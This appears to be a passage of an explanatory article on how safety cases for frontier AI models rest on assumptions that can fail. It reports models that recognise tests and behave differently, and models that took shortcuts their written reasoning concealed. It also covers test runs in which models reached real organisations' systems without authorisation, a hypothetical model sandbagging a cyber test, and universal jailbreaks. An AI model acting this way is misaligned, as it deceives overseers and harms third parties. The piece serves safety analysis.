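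The safety case didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to write a definition, which starts at $1 billion. The Knight Capital loss is too small to meet it, but the CrowdStrike outage does, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

In the second step, they found that nine of the eleven awareness tests were variations on the configuration file problem, so they counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model couldn't reliably do tasks like these, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use.

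The tests also mainly examined the model on its own. In use, a model may have tools, memory of earlier sessions and instructions that describe its surroundings. Together, these could supply some of the situational awareness it lacked in the tests. The reviewers listed eleven components of a realistic system, including the people who approve its actions, and concluded that DeepMind had tested one of them.

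The case relied on human oversight without specifying practical details such as who reviews the model's work and how quickly they can intervene. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. These conditions are too vague for an operator to maintain or a reviewer to check.

### Valid for four months

DeepMind expected its conclusion to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues call this boundary informal because DeepMind didn't tie it to measurable criteria. The four months, counted from the publication of DeepMind's paper, ended in September 2025, seven months before the review appeared.

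A time limit suits a condition that changes slowly, such as corrosion in a pipe, but a model's abilities can jump on the day its developer finishes a round of training or connects a new tool. DeepMind was also working to improve some of the abilities that the safety case assumed the model lacked. Situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so the assumption becomes less likely to be true with each year of successful product development.

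The reviewers want developers to state when a safety case stops applying and what should prompt a reassessment. For a hypothetical model that writes software inside a company, this might look as follows:

| What the reviewers ask for | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
| Validity boundaries: explicit conditions outside which the case no longer holds | Version 3.1 only, with no memory between sessions, no access to training code, and success in fewer than 3 of 11 awareness tests |
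| Re-evaluation triggers: events after which the developer must reassess the case | Further training, a new tool, a new group of users, or a sudden rise in any test score |
| Monitoring and feedback: data from use that reach the people who maintain the case | A weekly count of blocked actions and near misses |

Google's approach does include a margin. According to the review's account of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, the company sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels of ability. If a model stays under an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level. The margin serves the same purpose as the gap between one canister and four, but its size depends on how fast abilities can grow between tests.

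By October 2026 the inability premise was in doubt for Google's newer models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Google's safety report on that model. Google could not rule out that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A safety case for Argon therefore can't simply reuse the argument DeepMind made for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, though this doesn't show that the argument was wrong for the older model. Google now describes a platform for monitoring agents and responding to what they do. Keeping such safeguards on and working matters more as a safety case relies on them more.

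### When the model suspects a test

Good behaviour in a test is evidence about real use only if the model would behave in much the same way there. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage. They also examined whether the models could distinguish a test from real use, because the result is weaker evidence about real use if the models can.

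Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend).

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects 96% of tests, the testers will see misconduct in:

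*0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2% of tests*

If the model suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, the rate in use is 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%, which is more than twenty times the rate in the tests.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when the model suspects that it is being tested. After 1,000 tests with no misconduct, testers could normally be 95% confident that the true rate of misconduct is below about 0.3%. If only the 40 tests that the model didn't suspect are informative, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%.

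These are pessimistic assumptions, since a model may think about being tested without acting on the thought. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses evidence on this from Anthropic's audits. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

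OpenAI has measured such an effect, but in the opposite direction from the one people usually fear. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. The test measured whether a model respected warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

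| Measure | In the test | In real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Success at respecting warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use | Higher for all six models |

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should respect the warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warnings as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

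The second condition was therefore false for these models, although the error made them look less safe than they were. A developer can't assume that the next error will also make a model look less safe. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why some newer models behaved better in a later investigation. The explanation could be better training or greater awareness of being tested, and a developer would need to know which to make a safety case.

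More realistic tests help, but OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at noticing artificial details. A test that seemed realistic to one model may not seem so to the next, so the tests should be rechecked too whenever a new model is released. A developer could also try to show that a model's awareness of being tested doesn't change its behavior. Anthropic, in its published constitution for Claude, asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Anthropic could show that Claude does this, the 96% figure would matter much less.

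### The model in the test and the model in use

Even when a model behaves consistently, the tested version may not be the one people use. Barrett and colleagues note that developers keep updating frontier models between major releases, and that evidence that one version is safe doesn't guarantee the next one is. They want configuration management, which means controlling and recording every change and repeating the relevant tests.

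thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes a recent mismatch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic later released. For a claim about ability this is a cautious choice, much like starting an accident analysis from a bounding value. For a claim about behaviour it is less helpful, because later training could change how the model acts without making it more capable.

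In the same release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A safety case that relies on Fable's safeguards therefore can't cover Mythos.

Safeguards can also fail while they are switched on. In December 2025 the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak (a general way past a model's safety rules) rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. These findings support assuming that safeguards will delay a skilled attacker, but not that they will stop one.

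### The internet connection that shouldn't have been there

Test conditions can fail through ordinary mistakes. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet access, and at least one model was told this in its instructions. The connection was on because of what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with its evaluation partner, and the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. One model stopped when it recognised that it was on the open internet.

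According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the partner was Irregular, a company that made the same mistake in tests for OpenAI. One contractor's error therefore broke the same assumption for two developers. Telling the model that it is offline doesn't disconnect it. A test network with no physical or software route to the internet would have kept the condition true without relying on the two companies to understand each other.

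AISI had a related problem in July 2026, although it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The safeguards Anthropic uses on its general release models were off. Testers often remove safeguards to see a model's full ability, but then they can't rely on those safeguards to contain the test.

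AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them. By October, AISI could resume most of its work.

### The penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google accidentally broke another important condition during training. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use monitors, often other AI models, to check it for signs of misconduct. This works only while the written reasoning remains a reasonably accurate guide to what the model does.

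Training can destroy that honesty. If a developer penalises a model for writing about a forbidden shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. According to thezvi, Google therefore avoids training its models against its monitors or using the monitors' outputs as a training signal.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have seen an improvement while the reasoning was becoming a worse guide to the model's behavior.

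A rule against penalising written reasoning is an administrative control, and people can break it by accident. Google could add an engineered control, such as having the training software keep the reasoning away from whatever calculates the penalty. That control would still need surveillance, because software can have faults. The useful measurement compares what the model did with what it wrote, since counting the shortcuts it admitted would have hidden the problem.

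Training errors don't seem rare. HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem*, based on reporting by Axios, says that Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview in February after finding unwanted behaviour. A later internal review found problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including misconfigured tasks and opportunities to cheat.

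Monitoring is also becoming harder even when nobody makes a mistake. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a model's misconduct. They found that many are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A developer whose safety case relies on a monitor therefore needs to retest it with each new model, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

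### What developers commit to in writing

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a company-wide policy on how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A safety case concerns one system, but it often takes its thresholds from the framework. If the framework doesn't explain why a threshold is safe, the safety case relies on an unsupported assumption.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

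Stating and justifying assumptions falls partly under risk analysis and evaluation. In this area, the study scores companies on whether they define how much risk they will accept, set measurable thresholds and justify those thresholds with risk modelling. The median score was 17%, and even combining the best practices would give only 39%, the lowest of the four areas in the study. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

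The scores measure what companies write down, so a company could do better or worse in practice. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their study isn't fully independent of the DeepMind review, because Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI contributed to both. Still, the study found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, which matters for any safety case that relies on a framework. Without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision was sensible.

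### Keeping the case up to date

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed handling changing conditions by adapting the safety performance indicators that companies use for driverless cars. When an indicator changes, software identifies the parts of the argument that people need to revise. Building on this idea, Lee and colleagues would connect each claim to live measurements and to a record of who is responsible for the claim.

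Suppose a safety case includes the claim that a model can't carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without expert help. The developer links the claim to a test score that must stay below 20%. After an update the model scores 27%, so the software marks the claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. A named manager then has a week to restrict the model or produce a better argument.

This would be much better than discovering years later that nobody had revisited the claim. But an indicator based on tests is reliable only if the first two starting conditions hold. If the model recognises the cyber test and deliberately underperforms, the score stays at 15% and the software reports no problem. A dynamic safety case therefore also needs indicators from real use and a way to check that the tests still work.

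Developers already reassess their models after certain changes. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google carried out a full safety review of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models. The review found that the model might have reached an early warning level for help with weapons of mass destruction, and Google added precautions. The trigger worked, but it depended on someone judging the differences to be exceptional.

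Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. In April 2026 it judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is close to DeepMind's 2025 premise. The report lists several limitations, including that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, that abilities may change suddenly with scale, and that awareness of tests may be more common than Anthropic thinks.

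Stating the limitations is more candid than leaving the assumptions unstated. Attaching a measurement and a response to each limitation would be even more useful, because staff would then know what result would invalidate the argument.

Between reports, Anthropic assesses a new model's alignment risk as a change from the previous assessment, as thezvi describes. This saves work when the change is small, but small changes add up. If each of five releases raised a risk by 20%, no single increase would look dramatic, yet the risk would end up about two and a half times as high. Anthropic can limit this problem by comparing each new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model it assessed in full.

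### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a safety and security chapter for the models that pose the greatest risks. A company that signs the chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. In the report, the company must justify why the risks are acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

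The company must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, and one of the listed conditions coming true. For its most capable models, the company must normally provide an update at least every six months. These rules cover much of what Barrett and colleagues recommend.

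Signing the code is voluntary, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is one way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The company also chooses which conditions to list. It could write "a significant increase in capability", which would leave almost as much room for argument as "immediate successors". The requirement's usefulness will depend on whether the AI Office rejects such wording, the way ONR's inspectors challenge words like "approximately" in operating rules.

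California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models used only inside the company, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives companies' commitments some force, but it may also encourage companies to make them vague so that they are harder to violate.

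No federal law in the United States yet sets comparable rules. In early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would add:

| Proposal | What it would add |
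| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards in its revised form |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would put the government in a position similar to a nuclear regulator's. Evaluators inside a company could check whether the model in use is the one that was tested and whether its safeguards are on, which outsiders can rarely see.

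The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These limits could help keep true the assumption that a model's immediate successors will not be much more capable than it is. Most of the draft act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, more than four times as long as DeepMind expected its 2025 safety case to last.
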